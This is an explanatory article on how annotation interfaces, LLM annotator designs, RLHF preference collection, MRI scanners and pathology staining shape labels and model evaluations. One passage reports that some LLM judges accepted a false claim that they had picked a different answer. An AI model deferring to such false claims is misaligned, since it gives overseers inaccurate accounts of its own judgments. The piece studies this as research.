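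It is much less clear whether Claude's test favoured Claude. Claude's lead over Grok shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, and its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol also shrank, as one would expect if the test had favoured it. But its lead over Sonar grew from 12.8 points to 14.4. On Kimi's version, Claude's average rank was 1.8 and Grok's was 1.9, a difference of one place in one of the ten cases. The researchers conclude that Claude's advantage can survive a change of author, although the choice of author may still play a role. Ten cases are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

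A larger experiment of the same kind found no systematic advantage for models on tests they had written. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025) describes a method by which language models write tests of whether other models produce secure code. Its researchers had an entirely different set of models write 40 more scenarios. Difficulty changed slightly, but the two versions ranked the tested models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation above 0.9. To check for favouritism, the researchers compared the models that had written each version with models that had written neither. This comparison helps distinguish favouritism from a general change in difficulty, which would affect the neutral models too. The *DRBench Pro* experiment had three neutral models, but it did not test any Kimi model on the version that Kimi had written.

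## Changing only the labelling screen

When models score lower on a rebuilt test, several things have usually changed at once, including the examples, the people who labelled them and the year. Researchers can isolate the effect of the labelling procedure by keeping the examples fixed and randomly assigning annotators to different versions of the task. Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) did this in *Annotation Sensitivity*, using tweets that might contain hate speech or offensive language. They varied the annotation instrument, which comprises the screens, questions, order and instructions used to collect labels. They call the effect of these choices on the labels, and on the models trained with them, "annotation sensitivity".

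### Five layouts for the same tweets

The team took 3,000 tweets from an existing collection of 25,000 and gathered new labels for all of them. In late 2022 they recruited 917 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone read the same tutorial, which defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to humiliate or insult its members. It defined offensive language as language that is highly offensive to some people but is not hate speech. The tutorial also said that a tweet could contain both, so the boundary between them was not entirely clear.

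Each person labelled up to 50 tweets in one randomly assigned layout, and three people labelled every tweet in each layout.

| Layout | What the annotator did | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Ticked hate speech, offensive language, both or neither on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| B | Judged a tweet for hate speech, then for offensive language on the next screen | 58.8% | 29.6% |
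| C | As in B, but offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| D | Judged all their tweets for hate speech, then all of them again for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| E | As in D, but offensive language first | 59.0% | 31.8% |

Annotators using layout D found a quarter more hate speech than those using layout A. Because annotators were randomly assigned, the layout is the most likely cause of a gap that size. The smaller gaps are less certain. Kern and colleagues report that the 1.4-point difference in hate speech between B and C is clearly significant, but a rough calculation that treats every label as independent gives only about two standard errors.

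The team deliberately chose tweets with varying levels of disagreement, and the three people who labelled them for the original collection had disagreed on nearly two thirds. So the layout probably mattered more than it would in an ordinary sample of tweets.

The team took each tweet's majority label in each layout and compared the layouts using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between pairs of layouts, alpha ranged from 0.63 to 0.74 for offensive language and from 0.48 to 0.60 for hate speech. Part of this disagreement would have occurred even with identical layouts, because different people labelled the tweets in each layout and one person can easily change a majority of three. The experiment did not repeat any layout, so it cannot show how much. Layouts B to E agreed with each other on offensive language at 0.70 to 0.74,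 but with A at only 0.63 to 0.66, which is better evidence of a layout effect.

### Small effects on accuracy, larger ones on predictions

The team then trained BERT, a language model that researchers often adapt to sort text, on the labels from each layout. They used 2,250 tweets for training and 750 for testing, and repeated each training run ten times with different random starting points. The table shows balanced accuracy on test labels from all five layouts combined. This measure averages a model's accuracy on tweets with the label and on tweets without it, so guessing scores 50%.

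| Layout of the training labels | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| A | 77.2% | 69.0% |
| B | 79.2% | 70.4% |
| C | 80.2% | 68.1% |
| D | 79.7% | 70.1% |
| E | 79.4% | 69.6% |

The best and worst layouts differ by 3.0 points for offensive language and 2.3 for hate speech. On ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model ranks tweets regardless of the cutoff, they differ by 2.0 and 1.2 points respectively. Kern and colleagues call the differences in performance considerable, but they are small compared with the drops on the rebuilt ImageNet test.

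The layout had a larger effect on which tweets the models flagged. For offensive language, models trained on labels from B to E agreed closely with each other, with alphas of 0.86 to 0.90, but their alphas with the model trained on A were only 0.68 to 0.75. If two models each flag about half of all tweets, an alpha of 0.70 means they disagree on about 15% of them. On a platform that removes flagged posts, that would affect many users, even though the models are almost equally accurate. For hate speech, alphas between models ranged from 0.75 to 0.84, well above those between the label sets themselves, probably because training on thousands of labels averages out some individual annotators' quirks.

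Models did no better when their training and test labels were collected with the same layout. The layout used for the test labels generally affected scores more than the layout used for the training labels. For example, models that predicted offensive language scored lower on test labels from D than on those from E, whichever layout their training labels came from. If a developer changes the labelling screen and then sees a lower score, the model may therefore be just as good and the new test labels harder to predict.

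### Question order, fatigue and least effort

Survey researchers have long known that the wording and order of questions change people's answers, and that this affects questions of opinion more than questions of fact. Whether a tweet is hateful is partly a matter of opinion. Kern and colleagues discuss several possible mechanisms, but their experiment can't distinguish between them.

Question order can affect the labels. In an earlier experiment by four of the same researchers, people labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In the five-layout experiment, the difference was in the same direction but smaller, at less than two percentage points both between layouts B and C and between D and E. For offensive language, order made almost no difference when the two questions alternated.

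Fatigue could explain the results for D and E, where people went through the same tweets twice. Both labels were less common in the second pass. The rate for hate speech was 33.5% when it came first and 31.8% when it came second, and the rates for offensive language were 59.0% and 54.4%. The models also predicted the second-pass labels for offensive language less well, as one would expect if people had become bored or careless. But Kern and colleagues did not test for fatigue directly, for instance by measuring response times.

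The third mechanism is *satisficing*, survey researchers' term for settling for a good enough answer to save effort. In layout A, an annotator could tick the first box that fitted and move on. Since the hate speech box came first, this would lead annotators to miss some offensive language, which was rarest in A. Satisficing less easily explains why hate speech was also rarest there. Perhaps seeing both options together made annotators think more about the difference and become stricter about what counts as hate speech. Kern and colleagues say in hindsight that they should have included a sixth layout with the order of the boxes reversed.

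The researchers suspect that layout A is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks. None of the five layouts was clearly best, so they recommend mixing layouts within a dataset. They also suggest that poor documentation of such choices may explain why ImageNet and CIFAR-10 were hard to replicate. This is plausible, but their experiment included no images, and naming an object leaves less room for opinion than deciding whether something is insulting.

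### Language models as annotators

Many researchers now have language models do this kind of labelling. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, gave the same 3,000 tweets to seven models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. They kept the definitions the same and combined three choices:

- The model judged offensive language and hate speech in one request, with either one first, or in two separate requests.
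- It received tweets one at a time or in batches of six.
- It gave only labels, or labels with a confidence score from 0 to 100%.

This makes 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 designs. The team ran each design three times on every model, which produced about 756,000 labels for each of the two categories.

They measured agreement with kappa, which, like alpha, corrects for chance. If $p_o$ is the share of tweets on which two label sets agree and $p_e$ the share on which they would agree by chance, then

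$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Suppose two label sets each mark 30% of tweets as hate speech. They would agree by chance on $0.3^2 + 0.7^2 = 58\%$ of the tweets. If they actually agree on 90%, kappa is $(0.90 - 0.58)/(1 - 0.58) \approx 0.76$.

That is the median kappa between two designs of the same model. The median was 0.91 between repeated runs of one design, which in this example would mean agreement on about 96% of tweets. It was only 0.54 between the model's labels and the majority label from the human annotators.

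Repeated runs agree because each run draws its answers from the same probabilities. If a model has a 98% chance of answering "hate speech" for a tweet, three runs will give the same answer about 94% of the time. A new design changes the probabilities. If the chance for a borderline tweet moves from 40% to 60%, the usual answer changes to "hate speech". Reiter and colleagues compared designs using each design's majority answer over three runs, which removes much of the random variation. The drop from 0.91 to 0.76 therefore probably understates the difference.

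The same design change could affect models in opposite ways. Putting six tweets in one request raised the rate of hate speech labels for three models and lowered it for four. The change also lowered the rate of offensive language labels by an average of 5.9 points. Much of that drop came from Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest Llama model in the study, whose rate fell by 20 points. The average fall for the other six models was about 3.5 points, and GPT-5.4's rate barely changed. GPT-5.4 was the steadiest model overall, but its usual label still changed with the design for about 14% of tweets. The study included no Claude or Gemini models.

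### What a variance inflation of 76.7 means

When a researcher estimates what share of tweets is offensive, the usual margin of error covers only sampling error. Reiter and colleagues calculated 252 such estimates for each category, one for every combination of model, design and run, and split the variation among them by source. The table gives standard deviations in percentage points. "Inflation" is the total variance up to that row, divided by the variance from sampling tweets alone.

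| Source of variation added | Offensive: standard deviation | Offensive: inflation | Hate speech: standard deviation | Hate speech: inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tweets | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.86 | 1.0 |
| Repeated runs | 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.38 | 1.2 |
| Task design | 5.60 | 57.7 | 5.72 | 45.5 |
| Choice of model | 3.25 | 76.7 | 6.93 | 110.6 |

Variances are squared standard deviations, and they add up. For offensive language,

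$$\frac{0.75^2 + 0.36^2 + 5.60^2 + 3.25^2}{0.75^2} \approx 76,$$

or 76.7 before rounding. The margin of error grows with the square root of this number, so it becomes nearly nine times as wide. For offensive language it goes from 1.5 points either way to 12.8, and for hate speech from 1.7 to 17.7. An estimate of offensive language from one arbitrary model and design is then about as uncertain as one from a random sample of 39 tweets with no uncertainty about the labels.

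For offensive language, task design accounts for about three quarters of the total variance and the choice of model for a quarter. For hate speech, the choice of model accounts for about 60% and task design for 40%. On average, GPT-5.4 labelled 18.6% of the tweets as hate speech and GPT-4o-mini labelled 39.8%. Even after a researcher has chosen a model, the design alone still produces an inflation of 57.7 or 45.5. Both figures include differences in how the same design affects different models.

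The inflation figures are easy to misuse because they depend on the number of tweets, which affects only the sampling error. If the variation from model and design stayed the same, the inflation for offensive language would be only about 8 with 300 tweets, and about 750 with 30,000. The standard deviations of 5.6 and 3.25 points are more useful for judging other studies, but they still apply to someone who picks a model and design at random from this set, which includes the erratic Llama 3.1 8B. Someone who first checked several designs against careful human labels would probably do better. The standard deviations also come from the same disputed tweets as before.

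Human labels varied less than the models' labels, with a standard deviation across the five human layouts of 3.3 points for offensive language and 2.7 for hate speech. Across the six language-model designs without confidence scores, the figures were 4.6 and 5.1. The comparison is rough because the human and machine versions of the task differed. But testing a design on people doesn't show how it will affect a language model. Putting both questions on one screen lowered people's rate of offensive-language labels by 6.0 points, while asking both in one request raised the models' rate by 1.1 or 2.7 points, depending on the order.

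A simpler check would be to trust the labels for which the model reports high confidence. Reiter and colleagues conclude that this can't replace comparing designs, partly because asking for confidence itself changed the labels, raising the rate for offensive language by 2.3 points. Their results support confidence scores more than this conclusion suggests. Low confidence predicted fairly well which of GPT-5.4's labels would change under another design, with an AUC of 0.93 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). It was much less reliable for some other models, and it can't be used to predict how far the overall rate will move. The team didn't train any models on these labels, so they also don't know how much of the variation would carry over to such models.

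### How the question shapes preference data

Developers also collect human judgments to train chatbots, mostly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices, and the developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

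The developers decide what the annotators see. Some screens offer five options, from "A is much better" through "tie" to "B is much better". Others offer eight and no tie, so an annotator with no preference must still choose. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes interface design as more art than science because the effects of small changes are not well studied. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that developers choose and instruct annotators in very different ways, often without fully explaining why. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026), who treat RLHF as a kind of survey, reviewed OpenAI's public documents since 2017 and concluded that developers disclose too little about the process for outsiders to judge whose views a chatbot reflects.

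The most controlled experiments on this come from a simple driving game. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people the game's scoring, which included one point for a coin, minus one for each move and 50 points for reaching the goal. People then compared two short stretches of driving, which they could judge by the points earned or by how good the decisions were. A stretch where the car picks up a coin while driving away from the goal may rank higher by the first rule but lower by the second. Because everyone had learned the same scoring, the team could study how the procedure affected the way people used it to choose.

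They tried three changes:

- They displayed each stretch's points, or a number for how far its driving fell short of the best possible. Among 124 people in three groups, both displays clearly moved choices towards the matching rule, even though nobody told people to use the numbers.
- They trained people to apply one of the rules, with ten people per group. This also had a clear effect in the same game. When people moved on to a new game, only the training in counting points still had a significant effect.
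- They changed only the question, with nine people per group. "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" produced a small but significant shift towards counting points, compared with "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path showed better decision-making had no significant effect.

In a version of the game with random events, one rewording significantly shifted choices towards a rule it was not meant to encourage. Still, wording mattered less in these experiments than training or extra information, and the groups were small. The results don't transfer directly to chatbots because, as Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, most chatbot training compares single answers, for which the difference between these rules largely disappears.

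In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty people each chose the better of two chatbot answers in a series of comparisons and then explained their choices. Four times per person, the explanation page secretly showed the answer they had rejected and presented it as their choice. They did not object to 91% of these swaps. One person had chosen a sensible explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. After the swap, they praised the other answer, which calls Lucifer a planet, as specific and accurate.

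This shows that people can readily defend a choice they did not make, but it is weaker evidence that the original choice was arbitrary. In real data collection, nobody swaps the answers, and the pipeline stores the first click. The explanation page also showed only one answer, so people had to remember the other. Some gave reasons that fitted their original choice even though they had not objected to the swap, and Wu found that 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. The participants' ordinary choices matched the existing labels for the same pairs only 56.1% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, which is a more direct sign that the labels are unstable.

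Wu also tested how much wrong labels harm a reward model by flipping some of them at random. With 10% flipped, the model's accuracy on pairs of answers fell by only 0.9 points. The average difference between its scores for the better and the worse answer was more sensitive, halving in a small model when 16% of the labels were wrong and in a larger one when 33% were. As with BERT and the tweets, accuracy alone gave little sign that the labels had changed. Errors did much more damage when Wu concentrated them on close pairs, where people are most likely to be unsure.

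Using language models as judges does not remove the problem. Wu falsely told 15 models that they had chosen the other answer. Nine almost always corrected this, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of cases. When the models' earlier reasoning was missing from the conversation, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false claim in 51.7% of cases, up from 1.5%, but six of the 15 models still caught nearly every false claim.

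### Whether there is a preference to measure

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some answers express no preference. Political scientists call such answers *non-attitudes*. In the 1960s, Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. If an annotator has no view about two chatbot responses but has to click on one, the click looks the same in the data as a considered judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from measurement errors, such as when someone misreads the task. They also distinguish them from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever comes to mind, which at least show what those people were weighing.

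Their evidence comes partly from PRISM, a public dataset in which people rated chatbot answers from 1 to 100. They looked for people who had rated nearly the same exchange more than once, and found that the ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 of 683 pairs (20%). One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. They examined 44 cases with identical text and ratings at least 15 points apart, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences.

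The 44 cases in that last result include only inconsistent ratings, so their proportions don't show how common non-attitudes are in general. The team also assigned the categories largely by content. They assumed that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting, so they counted inconsistent ratings of greetings as non-attitudes. But those ratings may have varied because people in PRISM saw up to four answers to the same prompt, and a plain greeting may deserve a lower rating next to a warmer one than next to a broken one.

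The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are, from 0 to 100. For requests that Ghafouri and colleagues considered equivalent, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other and 17% were more than 30 apart. The less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points lower on average, and removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of the requests. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is biased towards leniency. But someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 will look consistent whether or not they read carefully, which could produce the same pattern. Removing inconsistent annotators might then discard lenient views along with careless ratings.

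Ghafouri and colleagues argue that better screening would not be enough, because the inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks. They also say that averaging over many annotators removes random errors but not those that lean in one direction. Better statistical models of noise could allow for some of this, but they think such models still wouldn't distinguish a weak preference from none. They concede that repeating questions costs money, and suggest doing it for a small share of the data. They also accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better, and that nobody has yet shown that filtering out inconsistent annotators improves a reward model.

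Other work on PRISM supports a more moderate view. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 29,347 ratings by 1,396 people and found stable differences in what individuals reward, especially in how much they like long answers. People who had asked for shorter answers, even in earlier conversations, gave length less weight in their ratings. This pattern would be unlikely if most ratings were noise. But how well people's stated priorities predicted their preferences depended on how Chen and colleagues measured the qualities people said they valued. For example, saying they valued factual answers predicted that people would favour models other participants considered factual, but not answers that scored higher on a measure of factuality computed from the text. The median number of conversations per person was only six, too few to estimate individual tastes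 well, and using personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points.

Preferences can also be very stable when averaged over many people. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected human judgments on where to place advertisements in chatbot answers. It split the data at random into two halves, estimated the overall preferences from each, and found a reliability of about 0.97. But all the annotators used the same interface, so this result, like the high agreement between repeated runs of a language model, shows only that the same screen would produce much the same preferences again. A different screen might not.

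## Brain scans and tissue slides from different hospitals

A labelling screen affects what annotators record about an example. In medicine, the label is often a fact that the screen can't change, such as a person's sex or whether a biopsy contains a tumour, but the image still depends on where and how it was made.

An MRI scanner picks up radio signals from the body while its magnetic fields change in a programmed sequence. The magnet, the receiving coil, the timing of the sequence and the software that turns signals into pictures all affect contrast and brightness. Even two scanners of the same model can give different results because their hardware, software and maintenance differ, as Caldera, Cavinato and Ieva (2026) point out in *Scanner-agnostic MRI harmonization via SSIM-guided disentanglement*.

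Tissue slides involve more manual work than brain scans. A technician cuts the tissue into thin slices and stains them, usually with haematoxylin and eosin (H&E), which turn cell nuclei blue-purple and most other tissue pink. A slide scanner then photographs the slide. Laboratories differ in how they cut the tissue, how strong their dyes are and which scanner they use. Pathologists learn to overlook a slightly pinker slide, but the extra pink changes the pixel values that a neural network takes as input, just as differences in the tissue do.

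### How a trace becomes a shortcut

Such traces do the most harm when they are correlated with the diagnosis. Suppose North is a specialist hospital where 80% of the patients scanned have a disease, and South is a general hospital where 20% do. Each contributes 1,000 scans to a dataset. A model learns to recognise the hospital from the contrast of its scans, and labels every North patient ill and every South patient healthy.

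| Hospital | Ill | Healthy | Correct answers from the hospital alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 800 | 200 | 800 |
| South | 200 | 800 | 800 |

The model is right 1,600 times out of 2,000, an accuracy of 80%, without using any sign of the disease. It misses every ill patient at South. If the developers hold back a random sample of the scans as a test set, that set will have the same mix of patients, and the model will score about 80% again. At a third hospital, where half the patients are ill, the same rule is no better than guessing.

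A more realistic model combines the trace with real signs of disease. By Bayes' rule,

$$\text{odds of disease after the scan} = \text{strength of the signs} \times \text{odds before the scan}.$$

Suppose a scan shows signs that are three times as common in ill people as in healthy ones. At North, the odds of illness before the scan are 4 to 1, so the signs raise them to 12 to 1, a probability of 92%. At South, they raise the odds from 1 to 4 to 3 to 4, or 43%. The same brain would therefore get a positive result at North and a negative one at South. Using each hospital's disease rate in this way is statistically sound while the rates stay the same, and doctors at specialist clinics reason similarly. It goes wrong when the rates change, or when a new hospital's scanner produces pictures like North's.

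### Two brain studies with similar protocols

Glocker, Robinson and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning with Multi-Site Imaging Data*, tested how much of a trace remains under nearly ideal conditions. They took brain scans of 296 people from Cam-CAN, a study of ageing in Cambridge, and 296 from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and matched the two groups by age and sex. Both studies used Siemens scanners with the same magnetic field strength, number of coil channels and type of sequence, but the scanner models and some of the timings differed.

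The team then processed all 592 scans the same way, removing the skull, correcting uneven brightness, aligning each brain to a template, and rescaling the intensities to a common mean and spread. A random forest, a model that combines many simple decision trees, still identified which study a scan came from 97.0% of the time, although the remaining differences were not obvious to the eye. Accuracy rose to 98.8% when the team also stretched the brains to a standard size. With maps showing only the estimated grey matter, accuracy was still 80% to 97%, depending on the software and alignment.

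Volunteers matched by age and sex can still differ in other ways, so some of this accuracy may come from the people rather than the scanners. The experiment also tested standardised processing more than identical acquisition. It shows that a careful common pipeline can't be relied on to remove differences already present in the scans, but it doesn't show how similar the scans would have been with the same scanner model and timings.

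To see whether the traces affected a medical prediction, Glocker and colleagues trained models to tell women's brains from men's. In the table, "rigid" alignment only moves and rotates the brain, while "affine" alignment also changes its size and proportions.

| People used | Accuracy, rigid | Accuracy, affine |
|---|---|---|
| Both studies, matched | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Cam-CAN only | 81.4% | 77.7% |
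| UK Biobank only | 84.5% | 81.1% |
| All women from Cam-CAN, all men from UK Biobank | 94.6% | 99.0% |
| Sexes split 80/20 in one study and 20/80 in the other | 85.9% | 84.8% |
| Trained on Cam-CAN, tested on UK Biobank | 81.4% | 73.7% |
| Trained on UK Biobank, tested on Cam-CAN | 78.0% | 62.2% |

When all the women came from one study and all the men from the other, the model could score 99.0% by recognising the study. The 80/20 split is closer to what carelessly pooling hospital data might produce. It inflated scores by 3 to 5 points, which would be easy to mistake for a better model.

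The last two rows give accuracy at an unfamiliar site. With rigid alignment, accuracy was about three points lower than within the tested study, a difference that could be due to chance with 296 people. With affine alignment, the model trained on UK Biobank lost more than 15 points on Cam-CAN. Affine alignment removes differences in brain size, which help predict sex and look much the same on any scanner. The model must then rely on subtler features that transfer less well. A similar scanning protocol was therefore nearly enough to preserve accuracy at a new site when the biological signal was strong, but not when it was weak.

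### Scanning the same people twice

Scanning the same people at several sites measures scanner effects more cleanly. Data from these "travelling subjects" and paired scans from different machines are both rare and cover only a few scanners, according to Islam, García Cuenco and colleagues (2026) in *Frozen Site-Probe Accuracy Is Not a Standalone Harmonization Score*.

In *An evaluation of image-based and statistical techniques for harmonizing brain volume measurements*, Lu, Zuo and colleagues (2025) scanned 39 healthy people twice in one session on one scanner, changing only the scanning sequence. In the 27 people used for testing, measured whole-brain volume differed between the two scans by 4.2% on average, the volume of the hippocampus by 3.6%, and that of the cerebellum's white matter by 32%. The brains had not changed between scans, so sites that agree on one sequence can avoid a large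 source of error. Lu and colleagues nevertheless describe standardising scans in advance as limited in its effect and often impractical, because sites have different equipment.

ADNI, a long-running North American study of Alzheimer's disease, gave its sites a common scanning protocol with versions for different makes of scanner, but differences between scanners remained. Reinhardt, Liu and Kundu (2026), in *Spatially-Informed Image Harmonization Results in Improved Scanner Effect Removal and Prediction*, analysed 2,108 scans of 818 people from 58 ADNI sites, each with one scanner. They divided the brain into small cubes and compared the average thickness of the cortex in each cube between scanners, after adjusting for age, sex, diagnosis and a gene linked to Alzheimer's. Thickness differed significantly in 92% of the cubes.

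That percentage may include very small differences, since with so many scans even these can be statistically significant. The differences between scanners also include differences between patients, because each person visited only one site, and a typical site had only 14 patients. The result still makes it unlikely that the common protocol removed all scanner effects, but it doesn't show how much larger they would have been without it.

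### Correcting the numbers with ComBat

Harmonisation is the attempt to remove such differences afterwards. The best-known method, ComBat, comes from gene research, where repeats of one experiment can differ in similar ways. It works on measurements, such as the volume of a brain region, and treats each one as a sum of parts. For person $j$ on scanner $i$,

$$y_{ij} = \alpha + x_{ij}\beta + \gamma_i + \delta_i\,\varepsilon_{ij}.$$

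Here $\alpha$ is the overall average and $x_{ij}\beta$ is the expected effect of things like age and diagnosis. The scanner adds a constant error $\gamma_i$ and multiplies the remaining individual variation $\varepsilon_{ij}$ by $\delta_i$. ComBat estimates these quantities and then removes the scanner's part:

$$y^{*}_{ij} = \frac{y_{ij} - \alpha - x_{ij}\beta - \gamma_i}{\delta_i} + \alpha + x_{ij}\beta.$$

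Suppose a woman's hippocampus measures 2.9 ml when the model predicts 3.5 ml for someone like her. Her scanner reads 0.3 ml too low on average and exaggerates individual differences by a factor of 1.2. Her measurement is 0.6 ml below the prediction, and the scanner's constant error accounts for 0.3 ml of that. Dividing the other 0.3 ml by 1.2 leaves 0.25 ml, so her corrected volume is 3.25 ml. Estimates of a scanner's errors are unreliable when it has scanned few people, and ComBat usually stabilises them by using data from other brain regions.

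In the ADNI data, ComBat reduced the share of cubes with significant differences in average thickness from 92% to less than 0.5%. This is a weak test because Reinhardt and colleagues compared the same scans whose averages ComBat had adjusted. Their own version of ComBat, which also uses each cube's position in the brain, did about as well on this test but fitted the data better.

Lu and colleagues ran a stricter test, because each person was scanned twice and both scans should give the same volumes. They estimated ComBat's correction from 12 people and applied it to the other 27. In its simplest setting, ComBat cut the average difference in whole-brain volume between the two scans from 4.2% to 1.1%, but the difference for the hippocampus rose slightly, from 3.6% to 4.1%.

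ComBat can also remove the differences doctors are looking for. When Lu and colleagues simulated shrinkage of the hippocampus, ComBat preserved it if they had estimated the correction from separate training scans. Without those scans, shrunken and normal volumes could no longer be told apart after correction. A likely reason is that a difference shared by a whole group of scans looks just like a scanner effect. The same would happen at the two hospitals above if ComBat were run without data on which patients were ill, because it would attribute part of the disease's effect to North's scanner. If every ill patient were at North, even including that information would not help, because no data could separate the effects of the disease from those of the scanner.

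### Redrawing the whole scan

Image-based harmonisation changes the scan before anyone measures it. HACA3, one such method, uses a neural network to split a scan into a description of the anatomy and a description of the contrast. It then redraws the same anatomy with the contrast of a chosen target scan. In the comparison by Lu and colleagues, HACA3 brought the average difference between the two scans below 3% in every brain region, including the white matter of the cerebellum, although its training data included no scans from this experiment.

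Caldera and colleagues also separate anatomy from what they call style, but their method can redraw a brain in a neutral style that belongs to no particular scanner. They tested it on 2,169 scans, many of them from scanner models that were not in the training data. When models estimated a person's age from a brain scan, harmonisation reduced their average error from 4.1 years to 2.8. When models distinguished people with Alzheimer's from healthy people, it raised the AUC from 0.857 to 0.899. The second gain is less certain because it is about as large as the variation they report around each figure. Still, both tests measured how well models make a useful prediction, not just how similar the images look.

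### Asking a network where an image came from

Glocker and colleagues' first experiment was a source-classification test, in which a model has to say which dataset an image came from. If it does no better than guessing, the datasets may be interchangeable. Torralba and Efros introduced the test for photographs as a game called "Name That Dataset". In 2024 Liu and He revived it with three huge collections of web images, YFCC, CC and DataComp. Their network was right 84.7% of the time, compared with a third for guessing.

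Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, question what the network had learned. They note that 20 human experts had scored 45.4% on the same task, while a network with only 7,000 adjustable numbers had reached 72.4%. It seems unlikely that such a small network understood the pictures better than the experts did. The collections also differ in the original size of their images. Developers resize every image to the same dimensions before training, which leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size.

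To test this, they generated meaningless textures and gave them to three networks trained on the three collections. When the textures were 100 pixels wide, a size common in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. In another experiment, shrinking all images to half the usual size and then enlarging them lowered accuracy from about 85% to about 70%. Shrinking also destroys real detail, so the loss of resizing traces does not account for the whole 15-point drop, and much of the remaining accuracy is still unexplained.

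Saleknia and Sabokrou propose a different test. They used DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model, to describe each image's content, then used an algorithm to sort the descriptions into three groups without source labels. The groups matched the three collections only 47% of the time, so the researchers conclude that the collections differ little in content.

That conclusion is too strong. A simple classifier trained with source labels reached 66.9% on the same DINOv2 descriptions. Either those descriptions still contain traces of image size, or the collections differ in content in ways that the grouping missed. The second explanation is quite possible, because a grouping algorithm finds the most obvious groups. If two collections both contain dogs and beaches but in different proportions, it will separate dogs from beaches rather than one collection from the other.

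A source-classification test can therefore detect differences that don't matter for the task and miss ones that do. For example, networks could barely distinguish the original CIFAR-10 test images from the rebuilt ones, although models did clearly worse on the rebuilt set.

### When a failed site classifier misleads

MRI researchers often judge harmonisation by training a classifier to recognise the site from raw scans, then applying it to harmonised ones. If its accuracy drops, they conclude that the site effects are gone. Islam and colleagues checked this practice on ABIDE, a collection of 1,112 brain scans from 17 sites, using seven harmonisation methods. They chose one site as the target and measured how accurately classifiers recognised the other 16. Guessing gives an average accuracy of 6%.

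The result depended heavily on how the classifier was trained. Across five random starting points, its accuracy on scans harmonised by one method, CycleGAN, ranged from 13% to 59%, so the method could have appeared to succeed or fail depending on which classifier a researcher used. Blurring the scans, which does not harmonise them, brought accuracy down to 7%, lower than any real method did, because the classifier failed on images unlike those it had learned from.

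A new classifier trained on the harmonised scans could often still identify the site. For HACA3, the old classifier scored 25% and a new one scored 75%. A classifier given only the number of pixels at each brightness scored 71%. These results do not necessarily contradict Lu and colleagues' good results with HACA3, because the two studies measured different things. Harmonised scans can give nearly the same brain volumes and still carry a recognisable trace of the site, which a model trained on the images themselves could use as a shortcut.

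High accuracy from a site classifier does not prove that harmonisation failed, either. In raw scans, the outline of the head alone was enough to identify the site 73% to 86% of the time, and a method that preserves anatomy should not change that outline. Islam and colleagues used one slice per person, only 90 test subjects and mostly their own untuned versions of the methods, so their study does not show which methods work best, but it is strong evidence against relying on one site classifier. They recommend training several, including some on the harmonised scans, and checking separately whether the scans have moved closer to the target site.

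### The hospital in a tissue slide

Many pathology systems now build on foundation models, large networks that learn from huge numbers of unlabelled tissue images to turn a small patch of a slide into a list of numbers, called features. Developers then train a much simpler model on these features, for example to find tumours. The foundation model learns whatever patterns recur in its training images, including both the shapes of cells and a laboratory's staining.

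De Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) tested ten such models in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*. They used 2,000 patches of five cancer types from five centres in a public archive. A simple classifier using the models' features identified the centre with 93% to 99% accuracy, but the cancer type with only 69% to 83%. The comparison makes the models look slightly worse than they are, because some patches don't contain enough tissue structure to show which organ they came from.

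To measure which kind of information dominates, de Jong and colleagues introduced the robustness index. For every patch, they look up the 50 others with the most similar features and count how many share its cancer type and how many share its centre. The index is the ratio of the two totals:

$$R_{50} = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer type}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}$$

If an average patch has 28 neighbours of its own cancer type and 38 from its own centre, the index is 28/38, or 0.74. Phikon-v2 had this value, the lowest of the ten models. Only Virchow2 exceeded 1, with 1.2. Each slide supplied ten patches, so some neighbours may be similar because they come from the same patient, which would raise both counts.

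PathoROB, a later benchmark from a larger team, uses a stricter version. It ignores neighbours that match in both respects or in neither, and takes the share of the rest that match in biology:

$$RI = \frac{\text{same biology, other centre}}{(\text{same biology, other centre}) + (\text{other biology, same centre})}$$

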